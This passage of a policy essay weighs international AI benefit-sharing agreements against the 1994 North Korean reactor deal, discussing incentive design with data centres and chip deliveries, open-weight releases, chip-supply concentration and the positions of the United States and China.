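Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls for schemes that do not rely too heavily on American or Chinese control. But a payer wants to be able to stop paying if the recipient cheats. Neither side can have everything it wants, and a payment that only one side can end will look unsafe to the other.

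Christopher Lawrence's argument about the Korean reactors suggests a compromise. The payer could finance a data centre in the recipient's country and supply its chips in batches. If the payer walked away, it would lose its investment, and if the recipient did, it would lose the next batch. Unlike the reactors, the centre could open within a year or so, before either government had much time to change its mind. The centre would still be on the recipient's territory if the deal collapsed, so the payer would probably want some control over the chips.

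### Where the analogy breaks down

North Korea had a use for a power reactor but could have got the electricity in other ways. Frontier AI is commercially valuable in itself. Finke assumes that states would expect unrestricted AI development to bring a large and lasting increase in economic growth. If they did, paying a capable state to forgo it would cost far more than two reactors and some oil. The draft treaty limits the payment needed by letting members keep using existing systems, but they would still give up the benefits of later ones.

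AI also spreads without any treaty. Dennis and colleagues observe that people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots, so benefit sharing may be redundant. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) makes a similar point about consumer products, but argues that many countries need investment in infrastructure to run advanced systems. North Korea was desperately short of oil in 1994. A payer today would likewise have to offer states something they could not simply buy, which probably means chips or data centres rather than subscriptions.

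Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this wider access as a benefit to be weighed against the risks of each release. But wider access is a serious problem for a deal based on restraint. Hatz reports that researchers see no direct nuclear parallel to a published model, and that such releases could undermine controls on hardware.

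AI develops quickly, so inspectors and diplomats would have far less time than they had in Korea, and a list of prohibited methods could be out of date within months. But the payer could deliver chips quickly, whereas North Korea waited eight years for concrete to be poured for the reactors it was promised.

Private companies would also matter more in an AI deal than they did in the North Korean one. KEDO had to replace one turbine supplier that refused to take part. Companies own most of the chips and models that governments would promise to share, so a few refusals could stop an AI deal. But the small number of chip suppliers makes it easier to withhold chips from states that break the rules. Belfield writes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of controlled nuclear equipment.

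Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who stress such differences. She argues that it can still provide useful concepts and warnings about what to avoid, and that it lets people discuss ambitious ideas that would otherwise seem unrealistic. Her argument is a reasonable defence of using the Korean case to find questions for AI negotiators, but it does not support predictions that an AI deal would collapse after eight years or that states would cheat as North Korea did.

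North Korea is also an extreme case. It was poor, isolated and still formally at war, and its leaders came to see the bomb as protection for their own lives. Most countries that might accept AI benefits have no frontier programme, so they would lose little by promising restraint. Belfield expects the cost of training to exclude all but the richest companies and states. Some countries might start programmes in the hope of a buy-out, but they would first need chips that the exporters could refuse to sell.

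The United States and China are the countries whose restraint matters most, and in one respect they may resemble North Korea more than smaller states do. If either government came to believe that it needed frontier AI to survive, chips and revenue shares would be poor compensation for giving it up. It would want confidence that its rival had stopped too.
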